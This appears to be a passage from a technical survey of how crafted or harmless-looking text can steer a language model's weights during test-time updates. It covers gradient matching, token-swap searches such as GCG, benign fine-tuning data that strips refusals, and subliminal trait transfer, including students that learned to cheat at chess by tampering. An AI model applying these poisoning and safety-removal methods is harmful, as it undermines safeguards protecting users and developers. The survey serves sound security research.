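Ordinary text still contains many words and numbers that are hard to predict, such as names, prices and part numbers. "Brellin", the invented descaling powder, would have a high loss the first time it appeared on a page. Chat messages can be hard to predict as well. Feng and colleagues used Hu and colleagues' method with a threshold of 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. The method skipped at most 2% of their attack messages for any model.

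The rescaling done by AdamW, and by Adam, the optimiser it is based on, complicates the argument further. Adam keeps running averages of each entry of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step it has no history, so it divides each entry by its own size. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) gives the exact form, in which weight number i changes by

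−η g_i / (|g_i| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Unless an entry is about as small as ε, its weight moves by almost exactly η, and the gradient decides only whether it goes up or down. The inventors of Adam, Kingma and Ba, pointed out that the effective step size doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient, as *Dissecting Adam* (2017) recalls.

If the small model takes one Adam step with η = 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5 and the target's probability of "yes" goes from 0.119 to 0.182. This happens whether the model gave the final "yes" in the attacker's text a probability of 0.23 or 0.99, so surprising text no longer has an advantage.

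In ordinary training, the first step is one of many thousands and hardly matters. But if a service starts a fresh optimiser for each request and takes one step, that first step is the whole update. Later steps restore little sensitivity to gradient size. With Adam's usual settings, a second gradient half as long as the first and pointing the same way still produces a step 93% as long as the first.

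The attacker now has to match something different. To a first approximation, the adversarial loss changes by

−η Σ (∂L_adv/∂θ_i) × sign(g_i)

so what counts is whether the signs of g agree with the adversarial gradient, especially at the weights where that gradient is large. A text can score well on the plain inner product and badly on this one. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.11 between estimates based on plain gradients and the true contributions of training examples under Adam. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 0.74 for the plain estimates, so it is unclear how badly the simpler formula misleads. Signs are also awkward to optimise, because a small change to the text has no effect on the sum until some entry crosses zero.

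Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this kind of alignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf took the first Adam step for several kinds of text and compared its direction with the gradient of a score that is higher when the model prefers bad answers to good ones. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat, and about 0.000003 for a random direction.

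The toy example's cosine of 0.6 is therefore very generous, although a cosine of 0.02 is far above chance in a space with so many dimensions. Harmless chat also moved the score in the bad direction, slightly more than insecure code did. When Nadaf compared the same code with and without an educational framing, the difference was about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. An experiment with crafted text would need ordinary text as a control, since training on almost anything could make the attacker's answer more likely.

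### What is easier than with photographs

The text attacker's greatest advantage is probably knowing the starting weights. The attacker who poisoned photos could not know them, but an update to an open language model starts from weights the attacker already has.

The alignment also doesn't have to last beyond the update, and even over ten steps the attacker can compute every intermediate set of weights.

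The attacker may also write a much larger share of the training data than someone poisoning a photograph dataset can alter. A web page of a thousand tokens could fill a test-time batch. If the page shares the batch with other text and the service averages the loss over tokens, its influence is roughly proportional to its share of the tokens. Under Adam, the crafted passage's gradient has to outweigh the gradient from the rest of the batch at each weight where the passage is meant to decide the sign of the update.

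Text length affects the size of the update even when the attacker writes the whole text. *LESS* (2024), a method that uses gradients to choose training examples for a given task, found that longer answers had smaller average gradients. Comparing gradients by their inner product therefore favoured short examples and led to worse choices, so the method switched to cosine similarity. Under plain gradient steps, a smaller gradient means a smaller update, so padding a crafted sentence with a long, innocent article tends to shrink the update.

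Finally, a text is easy to test. With an open model, the attacker only has to run a few gradient steps on the text and ask the question, whereas testing a set of photos requires training a classifier on it.

### What is harder

A classifier trains on each poisoned photo many times over a long run, so small changes to its weights can add up. A test-time update has to produce its whole effect in perhaps one to ten steps, at a learning rate the provider chose to keep the model usable.

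With text, the attacker also writes the labels, because the next-token loss treats each word as the label for the words before it. In the photo attack, somebody else labelled the pictures, and the label "Labrador" already pushed the network towards the answer the attacker wanted. Writing the labels is an advantage for an attacker who doesn't need to hide anything. In the small model, one plain step on the target question followed by "yes" would raise the probability to 0.246, compared with 0.177 for the other text.

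But the labels are visible in the text, so any reader can see that a page that repeats the question about coffee machines and answers "Brellin" is an advertisement. To hide the aim, the writer has to leave out the answer and use other words to produce the same update. Every remaining token, including articles and commas, adds its own gradient, and most of these gradients are unrelated to the target.

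The writer also cannot change words by tiny amounts, as an attacker can with pixels. Replacing a word changes the label at that position and the context for everything after it, so one replacement can undo the benefit of another.

Services that train only part of the network limit the attack further. Updates to LoRA matrices, or to MLP layers in the last quarter of the model, can make only some of the changes that full training could. The attacker has fewer weight entries to match, which may help, but cannot change what the frozen layers do.

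The attacker may also not know some settings, such as the optimiser and how the service cuts text into batches. LoRA adds another unknown, because one of its two thin matrices usually starts with random numbers, and the same text gives somewhat different updates from different starts. With Adam, the update also depends on how the two matrices factor their product. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* shows that rotating two such matrices without changing their product can alter the result of an Adam step, but not that of a plain gradient step. A crafted text would therefore have to work across a range of plausible settings, much as Geiping and colleagues' photos had to work under random crops and shifts.

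Resetting the weights between requests limits the attack most. A poisoned classifier keeps its flaw for as long as its owner uses it, so the attacker can wait for the otter photo to turn up. Text crafted for a test-time update usually has to arrive in the same request as the question it is meant to affect. In many systems, the text is then also in the prompt, where it could influence the answer without changing the weights.

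## Searching for text that produces a chosen weight change

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the gradient that a text would need to produce. Finding a text that produces it is much harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

The model's first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A program can adjust an embedding slightly, as easily as it can adjust a pixel. But the table has one row per token, often 50,000 rows or more, and an adjusted embedding almost never matches any of them. A web page can supply only tokens, so the search has to end on embeddings that are in the table.

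Trying every text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Even within one sequence, there are about a million ways to change a single token.

### Swapping one token at a time

The oldest way round the problem uses the gradient to rank possible swaps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed it to fool text classifiers whose weights the attacker knows. Let J be the quantity the attacker wants to raise and ∇J its gradient with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b changes J by roughly

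(e_b − e_a) · ∇J

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One run forward and one run backward through the model give ∇J at every position, and scoring all the possible swaps then takes only multiplication. The program makes the best swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled a news classifier that reads text character by character on more than 90% of articles while changing at most 10% of the characters. The method rarely worked with whole words. Swapping a word changes a sentence's meaning more often than a typo does, so the researchers required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the old one. Under these rules, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

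The formula is also unreliable for words whose embeddings are far from the current word's. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current word is at 0, and the attacker wants to minimise a mismatch of (x − 1)². At 0 the mismatch is 1 and its slope is −2. For a word at 0.5, the formula predicts a drop of 1, and the real drop is 0.75. For a word at 3, it predicts a drop of 6, but the mismatch rises by 3. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the search introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), therefore uses the formula only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the swap with the best measured result.

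HotFlip and GCG are prompt attacks, but Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used token swaps to change a model through its training data. They wanted a sentiment classifier to give a positive rating to any sentence containing a chosen phrase, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". Each poisoned training example started as a sentence containing the title, and they swapped tokens until none of the title's tokens remained.

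To score the swaps, the program simulated one training step on the poison together with a batch of ordinary examples. It measured the adversarial loss after the step and differentiated back through the step to the poison's embeddings. The attacker didn't know the victim's weights or which examples would share a batch with the poison, so the program averaged over different batches and over models trained from different random seeds.

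With 50 such poisons among 67,439 training examples, the retrained classifier rated 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. With 50 poisons that named the film openly, it rated all of those sentences as positive. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The classifier poisons were incoherent phrases like "j flows brilliantly". The same method produced more natural text when the researchers used it to make a language model generate negative text about the Apple iPhone. One poison stated that "George Billboard" was the worst phone of 2011, which reads like a normal sentence apart from the strange name. After the model was fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments and 150 such poisons, nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. A search for "iPhone" would miss these texts, but anyone reading them would see that they criticize phones.

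### Blending tokens

Another approach makes the choice of token continuous. For each position, the program keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It feeds the model a mixture of embeddings in those proportions, say 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee". Gradient descent can adjust the scores gradually, and at the end the program draws an actual token for each position. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores during the search so that the mixtures behave more like the random draws that will replace them.

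*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) combines this technique with gradient matching so that the owner of a text collection can test whether someone else's model trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of random tokens and a random response of one to ten tokens. A program then searches for poisons whose gradient, computed at the weights of a model trained on clean data, points in the same direction as the gradient of this prompt-response pair. The owner adds the poisons to the collection, but the pair itself never enters the training data.

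The researchers then trained new models from scratch on data containing the poisons. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the tokens of the secret response were among the model's few most likely predictions so often that the chance of this happening without the poisons was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. The model did not have to give the secret response as its answer to pass this test. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better.

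Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training data, but the largest model trained on 10 billion tokens, so this could amount to nearly 500,000 poisoned tokens. A test-time update on a single page might use only a thousand. The target was also easy in one respect, because the model had not learned to favor any particular continuation of a random prompt, whereas it would already have learned answers to a question about coffee machines.

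The poisons were gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not included a term for readability in their search.

### Returning to readable text

*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GRADMM, a method for replacing private or scarce training data with a few synthetic texts that have the same gradient. GRADMM alternates between adjusting embeddings, which need not correspond to real tokens, to match the target gradient and turning them into text from left to right. At each position, a language model proposes the 200 most likely next tokens, and the program picks the one whose embedding is closest to the optimised one. A penalty pulls the embeddings towards the chosen tokens before the next round. After 30 rounds, a filter keeps the best texts.

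Fine-tuning on 68 of these texts raised the accuracy of Phi, a small language model, on film reviews from 69.6% to 90.0%. The texts had an average next-token loss of 5.2, compared with 5.5 to 7.7 for real reviews. Requiring readable text made the training data more effective. When the researchers left out the language model's proposals and took the nearest token each time, the loss rose to 13.3 and the accuracy fell to 80.8%.

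An attacker can't count on the same benefit. The synthetic texts read like film reviews, which makes sense because the target gradient came from real ones. One complained that the action was "not impressive enough to keep me away from the action center". The filter also discarded any text that didn't fit its label. An attacker who wants to disguise a text's aim has to find a match among texts about something else.

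Optimising embeddings, the continuous half of the problem, looks manageable even for fairly large models. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion weights directly on optimised embeddings, without converting them back into text. They optimised the predicted effect of the update on a set of reference examples, which is another form of the inner product in the one-step formula. With their largest data budget, their method beat an embeddings-only version of GRADMM in 35 of 36 combinations of model and task. But a web page can't contain embeddings, so an attacker still has to convert them into text.

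Having a language model write the text may work better than editing embeddings. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, where they altered a model's written reasoning so that a rival's "student" model would learn badly from it. The gradient-based method changed the embeddings slightly and replaced each one with the nearest token. The other method asked a large language model to rewrite the reasoning, using an instruction improved by testing many candidates on small student models. Both methods harmed the student's learning considerably, but the second did much more harm, bringing student accuracy below 20% on two sets of maths problems. The comparison doesn't settle which method would suit a targeted attack, because making a student generally worse is easier than teaching it one chosen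 answer.

### Choosing and ordering existing text

An attacker can also influence a model's weights without writing any text. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that change only the order in which the model receives its training examples. The order affects the final weights because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. The attacks reduced accuracy by less than 2 to about 80 percentage points, depending on the ordering, the batch size and the data.

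If a test-time update is a single step on a batch of separate documents, their order makes no difference because the update sums their gradients. Order can matter when a long input causes a hundred or more successive updates. Even then, a third party who wrote one of several retrieved pages controls only the order of the paragraphs on that page.

Selection is a better method for a stranger, who could compute the gradients of many natural passages and publish the one that matches best. But the returns diminish quickly. If match quality is normally distributed across passages, the best of 1,000 will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million 4.9, so searching a thousand times as many passages improves the result by only about half. The best matches may also be passages that openly discuss the target subject.

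### Training a generator to write the data

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) achieved the most precise control of weights through text so far. They trained a language model to write training data that would have a chosen effect on another model, rather than searching for individual texts.

The generator was a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights. It was told to rephrase Wikipedia articles but was given no information about the target. In the main experiments, the model to be changed was GPT-2. In each round, GPT-2 trained normally on the rephrased articles, and a formula scored how close its new weights were to the target. The generator then became more likely to produce the kinds of rephrasing that had helped. GPT-2 returned to its original weights before the next round.

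The difficulty is working out which of the many thousands of texts helped. Thrush and colleagues solved it with metagradients. They multiplied the loss on text number i by a weight w_i, which always equals 1 in the actual training. The reward for that text is

r_i = ∂Φ/∂w_i, evaluated with every w_i = 1

where Φ is the final score. A reward of 0.02 means that counting the text 1% more heavily in training would have raised the score by about 0.0002. The calculation runs backward through all the training steps, so it includes the effect of an early text on the gradients of later ones. The generator wrote four versions of each article, and the training favoured those whose rewards were above average for the group.

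In the best-known experiment, the target was a QR code. GPT-2's output matrix turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The researchers took the top left corner of the matrix, 21 by 21 entries, and assigned each entry a direction, up for one colour and down for the other. They minimised the average of

ln(1 + e^(−20 · Y · ΔW))

over the 441 entries, where Y is +1 or −1 for the desired direction and ΔW is the change in the entry. The expression is smaller when the two have the same sign. After GPT-2 had trained on the final generator's texts, the signs of the changes formed a QR code that could be scanned.

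The generator had to write almost 20 million texts over 200 rounds. In each round, GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 1,024 rephrased articles per step, or 98,304 articles of up to 128 tokens each. The researchers ran the experiment only once and did not separately test the generator on articles it had not seen. QR codes also contain error correction, so a code can scan even if some of its pixels are wrong.

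A smaller, more thorough experiment targeted a 6-by-7-pixel image of the number 67, and its final test used rephrasings of unseen articles. Random changes would get all 42 pixels right about once in 4.4 trillion tries. The researchers calculated the rewards through 96, 8 or 1 training steps, using either Adam or plain gradient descent (SGD) to train GPT-2. Only the version with 96 Adam steps got every pixel right. Its first run came close, and a second run with a different sample of articles succeeded.

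The SGD versions failed even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. With a single SGD step, the reward reduces to the plain inner product of two gradients, which can favour the wrong texts for a model that trains with Adam. But this mismatch can't fully explain the failure, because the researchers also used SGD for the final training of those versions.

### How readable the generator's texts are

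The texts that carry the 67 are mostly readable. One sample from the last round is a coherent account of the career of Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver, with some grammatical slips and an odd opening about correcting errors. An earlier sample calls him a firefighter, and another is a reply from the generator that it has not received an article. A reader would probably take these texts for poor machine paraphrases and could not see the image in them.

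Readability depends heavily on the target. In another experiment, which aimed to shrink the output matrix as a whole, the generator was producing strings of unrelated words by round 48. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the generator's original style, so nothing in the reward kept the texts readable. Restoring the penalty might make the texts more readable but the weight changes less precise.

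Two further experiments used targets closer to what an attacker would want. The score now measured how well the changed model predicted a particular kind of text after a single training step on 1,024 rephrased articles. The model being changed was the same Llama model that served as the generator. When the target was Spanish stories, the generator gradually stopped rephrasing the articles and wrote stories in Spanish. When the target was a random 32-character identifier, the generator learned to write it out, although nobody had shown it the identifier.

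These results show how much information the rewards contain, but they are discouraging for anyone who wants to hide the target, because the search found that the best way to make a model predict something was to write it out. If Brellin's maker used this method to promote its descaling powder, the generator would presumably fill its pages with the word "Brellin". The maker could ban the word, but Thrush and colleagues did not test this. The closest measurement is from Wallace and colleagues, whose success rate fell from 100% to 49% when they removed the film title.

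### From 98,304 texts to one page

The image experiments show that mostly readable text can produce a precise weight change, but not that a single page and a few update steps can do so. Each text needed to contribute only a very small bias, and the effect built up over 96 steps. The 67 texts rewarded through a single step were also tested with 96 steps of training, so even that version provides little evidence about what one update can do.

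The changes were also small, since 96 Adam steps at the learning rate used can move a weight by at most about 0.0005. The image is visible only to someone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and it doesn't need to affect any of GPT-2's answers. A test-time attacker, by contrast, needs a visible change in an answer and doesn't care what pattern the weights form.

Thrush and colleagues proved that, for plain SGD, their rewards approximate the ideal ones, with an error that shrinks as batches get larger and learning rates get smaller. Test-time training often uses small batches and relatively large steps, so the approximation may be less accurate there.

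An attack with one page, however, doesn't need most of this method, which uses the metagradient to divide credit among thousands of texts. When the researchers instead gave every text in a training set the same score, the generator learned little. If the training set is a single page, the whole score belongs to that page and there is no credit to divide. An attacker with a copy of the model could run the real update on each candidate page, measure the probability of the desired answer, and reward the generator accordingly. It is an open question how strong an effect such a generator could achieve with readable pages.

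### Recovering a text from its gradient

Privacy researchers study the reverse problem, called gradient inversion. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each computes gradients on its own texts and sends only the gradients to a central server. If the server can reconstruct the texts from the gradients, the organisations' data isn't private.

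Early attacks adjusted a dummy text until its gradient matched the one received, which is the same kind of search a poisoner would run. These attacks were better at finding the right words than at putting them in order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) alternated between a continuous search for the tokens and a separate search for their order. This method recovered up to 92.9% of the private text from BERT-type models, which read a whole sentence at once.

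Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, made use of the structure of the gradient. For a single layer, the gradient is a matrix of the form

Σ a_t δ_tᵀ, summed over the tokens t

where a_t is the layer's input at token t and δ_t the error signal, as before. Every column of this matrix is a mixture of the vectors a_t. A text of 16 tokens therefore produces a gradient whose columns span at most 16 directions, in a space with thousands. The attack looks for embeddings that keep the model's internal vectors within those few directions, one token after another.

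The attack reconstructed 16-token passages given to Gemma 3, a model with four billion weights, scoring 98.8 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens for one passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight. With the strongest noise tested, the scores fell to 71.1 and 19.4. The method also works less well as the number of tokens approaches the width of the layer, because the mixtures then fill the whole space.

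A short text is thus very closely tied to its gradient, which limits how well an attacker can disguise the text. If Brellin's maker computed the gradient of the question and the desired answer, inverting it would give back the same question and answer. A page about something else is unlikely to have the same gradient, so the attacker has to settle for a partial match, which can still be enough if the step is small.

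Kalikman and colleagues start from gradients that they know some text produced, so their success at inversion doesn't show that every gradient has a text that produces it. An attacker who wants a harmless-looking page to cause a particular weight change can't be sure that such a page exists.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't obtain a model's weights has to craft the text on a different model. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this with three sizes of the same design. On a victim with 135 million weights, poisons crafted on a model of the same size gave a result that had about a 1 in 1,200 probability of arising by chance. With poisons crafted on the model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability fell to about 1 in 30 billion. Large models therefore seem to work well for crafting poisons against small ones. All three models used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text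 into tokens. The researchers did not test a different tokenizer, which would change both the inputs and the words to be predicted.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried other model families. Twenty film reviews crafted using Phi raised accuracy from 68.6% to 89.4% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 62.3% to 87.0% on OPT-1.3B. But twenty real reviews picked at random brought the same models to 88.4% and 88.7%. The crafted reviews may have worked only because they were correctly labeled reviews, which would help any model.

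The same explanation fits the generator that learned to write Spanish. Thrush and colleagues found that its texts also helped a version of Llama that the optimisation had not targeted, but Spanish text should improve any model's Spanish. They tested the texts carrying the hidden images only on GPT-2, always from the same starting weights.

The effects of what a text openly says seem to transfer readily between models. The evidence that hidden effects transfer comes from models with the same architecture or tokenizer, where the effects survived a complete change of starting weights. An attacker targeting a published model doesn't need the effects to survive such a change, because the model's starting weights are known.

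## Harmless-looking text that weakens safety training

Making a model refuse fewer harmful requests looks easier than planting one chosen answer, such as a recommendation for Brellin. Late in training, developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless data can partly undo that training. This matters for test-time training because a content filter could block the five openly harmful examples used in the few-shot attack by Antonelli and colleagues, but it would have no reason to block harmless examples that had the same effect.

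### What "innocuous" means

Researchers call training data "benign" or "innocuous" in more than one sense. Most often they mean that an automatic content filter finds nothing harmful in it. This is a weak standard, since such a filter may also pass gibberish or the same sentence repeated ten times. A stricter standard is that the text reads like something a person would write for an ordinary purpose. An even stricter one might require the text to pass inspection by someone who suspects tampering and looks at the whole collection instead of one example at a time.

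Training examples that a user supplies can look odd as long as they pass the provider's filter, but text that a stranger plants on a web page has to seem ordinary to the page's readers.

### Selecting damaging examples from ordinary data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the one-step formula to find harmless examples that weaken safety training unusually strongly. They averaged the gradients from ten harmful requests with harmful answers, using only the first ten tokens of each answer. They then searched Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, for the 100 examples whose gradients were closest in direction to that average.

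This simple version failed. After fine-tuning on the 100 best matches from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 46.6% of harmful requests, but the 100 worst matches produced 53.1%. The method worked once He and colleagues also computed the average gradient for the same requests answered with refusals, and ranked each example z by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

The best matches then produced 66.5% and the worst 3.8%. One plausible reason is that harmful answers and refusals are both fluent replies to a user, so their gradients overlap, and the subtraction removes the overlap. An attacker who matched only the harmful gradient could end up matching mostly the part it shares with refusals.

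The original model answered none of the 520 test requests harmfully. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the harmful response rate to 13.0%, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. A second selection method, which compared the model's internal state at the end of each example instead of the gradients, reached 71.0%. On Dolly, the gradient method reached 53.3%, the internal-state method 31.8%, and random examples 8.2%.

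Many of the selected examples were arithmetic problems or lists, such as five tips for staying motivated. When He and colleagues took random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so training on answers that begin with "1." makes the model less likely to open with an apology. Lists were only slightly aligned with the harmful gradient, with a cosine of about 0.05, compared with about −0.04 for random examples.

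Later work dropped the harmful reference examples. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, scored each example by the squared length of its gradient, which favours text that the model predicts badly. More than 90% of the top examples had very short answers, and a model trained on such examples gave harmful but nearly useless replies of a word or two. Guan and colleagues therefore added a term that raises the score of examples with longer answers.

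Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Dolly examples chosen by Guan and colleagues' outlier method gave it a harmfulness score of 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.40 for He and colleagues' method and 1.21 for random examples. On Alpaca the two methods were about equal, at 3.47 and 3.52. The outlier method's advantage is therefore mostly convenience. Fine-tuning on so few examples, however they were chosen, also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Guan and colleagues point out that a developer would probably notice this and discard the model. Under test-time training, nobody has a chance to do so before the weights are reset.

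Similarity among the examples may matter as much as their similarity to harmful text. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by the model's internal representations and drew 100 examples at random from a group of list questions. These did about 16% more damage than He and colleagues' selection. Hsiung and colleagues also trained models to refuse using different subsets of safety data. Refusals usually held up somewhat better when the safety data did not resemble the later fine-tuning data. The largest difference was about 10 percentage points. An attacker who can read a model's safety data could exploit this by choosing text that resembles it.

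### Ten harmless examples in two stages

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, reduced the number of examples to ten and trained in two stages. They first trained the model to answer ten harmless questions with the same refusal, until it refused everything. They then trained it on the same questions with their normal answers, and it stopped refusing requests, including harmful ones. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1, an average of 94.84% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 97.25% after training on openly harmful examples.

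Without the first stage, the rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 92.57% to 4.42%. A normal model already predicts ordinary answers well, so training on ten of them hardly changes its weights. A model that has learned to refuse everything predicts them very badly, and Xie and colleagues found that the resulting gradients pointed in much the same direction as those of harmful examples, especially when the first stage was stronger.

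Order is therefore essential. Xie and colleagues also tested an older ten-example attack in which uniform answers came before varied ones. Shuffling the examples cut its success rate from 78% to as little as 8%.

The data is innocuous only in the sense that GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the filter, gave it the lowest possible harmfulness score. A person would still find a refusal to explain how to cook dinner strange. Xie and colleagues say such data should ideally withstand human inspection, but they measured only the filter's score.

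If a service resets its weights after every request, both stages would have to come in the same input, because a reset between them would undo the first. A long input that triggers many successive updates could in principle contain both stages in order. It is unknown whether a few passes over ten repeated refusals would be enough to make a model refuse everything.

### Harmless requests that a model tends to refuse

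Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles that of harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) exploited this mistake in an attack. They reworded harmless requests so that the model became more likely to refuse them, and paired each one with the ordinary answer to the original request. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to answer harmless requests it would have refused. They asked when this training also makes the model answer requests it should refuse.

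They first tried a crude version, adding alarming words to harmless requests and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps. The first number in each cell below is the share of these requests that the model refused before fine-tuning. The second is the share of truly harmful requests that it no longer refused afterwards.

| Position of the added words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
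| Before the request | 1.00 → 0.13 | 0.81 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| After the request | 0.72 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.06 | 0.94 → 0.05 |
| Scattered through it | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.32 | 0.91 → 0.69 |

Putting four alarming words at the end of the request caused about as much initial refusal as scattering the same words through it (0.94 and 0.91), but the attack success rate was 0.05 with the words at the end and 0.69 with them scattered. Wang and colleagues explain the difference as a shortcut. If the words always come at the end, the model can fit the training data by ignoring whatever is there, and its refusals elsewhere stay intact. Scattering the words removes this shortcut, so the model has to become less inclined to refuse in general.

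Each cell comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much. Wang and colleagues tested whether the switch from refusing to answering causes the harm. They paired reworded requests with refusals instead of answers, which should leave safety intact if this explanation is right. Both resulting models refused all the harmful requests, but one also refused every ordinary request and the other refused two thirds of them, so the test was inconclusive.

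In the main experiment, a program reworded the whole request instead of adding words. The researchers fine-tuned three models for 300 steps on 1,000 such pairs, and another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| He and colleagues' selection from Alpaca | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
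| Reworded requests with ordinary answers | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The reworded data did clear damage, but much less than openly harmful data did. The attack success rate, 94% for Llama-3.1-8B, overstates the damage because Wang and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, including replies that gave no real help.

The selection method of He and colleagues had little effect in Wang and colleagues' tests, although He and colleagues had found a large effect on Llama-2 and a fairly large one on Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices, while He and colleagues trained the whole model, and the two studies used different judges, so the newer models are not necessarily more resistant. Still, the older percentages are a poor guide to how selected examples would affect a current model.

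Mixing in other data weakened the attack in one test but not in another. With half of 1,000 examples reworded and the rest ordinary, the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-3B was 15%, and it passed 70% only when nine in ten were reworded. But when the researchers kept all 1,000 reworded examples and added 2,000 dialogue summaries, the rate stayed at 96%. The number of crafted examples may matter as well as their share, or other data may counteract them more when it looks similar to them. Other text in the same batch as a planted page could therefore weaken the page's effect or leave it largely unchanged.

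Llama Guard, a content filter, flagged none of the reworded pairs and 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca examples. The wording is often clumsy. For example, one request refers to the "ethical concerns or dilettantisms" of a surveillance tool. Wang and colleagues report no test with human readers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed on when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

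Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical explanation, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J contains the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The inner product of this step with d is

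η|Jd|²

which is never negative. The step therefore cannot take the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

This argument covers a single small step, which suits test-time training fairly well, and an attacker can make the teacher from a published model's own weights. But the calculation assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, which are the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A text contains only the tokens sampled from those probabilities, so it conveys the same information with far more noise. This is probably one reason the experiments need thousands of examples.

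A teacher's preference can sometimes transfer to a student that doesn't share its base model. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned many small models on number sequences and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students passed this test, and the median gain in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed and the median gain was 0.8 points.

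The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaked at certain LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues later produced it with full training. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. If a service trains on a page as plain text and then answers a question in its usual chat format, there is the same mismatch between the training context and the context in which it answers.

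The evidence for harmful behaviour is mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the misalignment that passes between models as diffuse and modest. Dubiński and colleagues got a larger effect with a narrower trait. Their teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which a web page wouldn't contain. However, text alone was enough to pass on a skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at the task.

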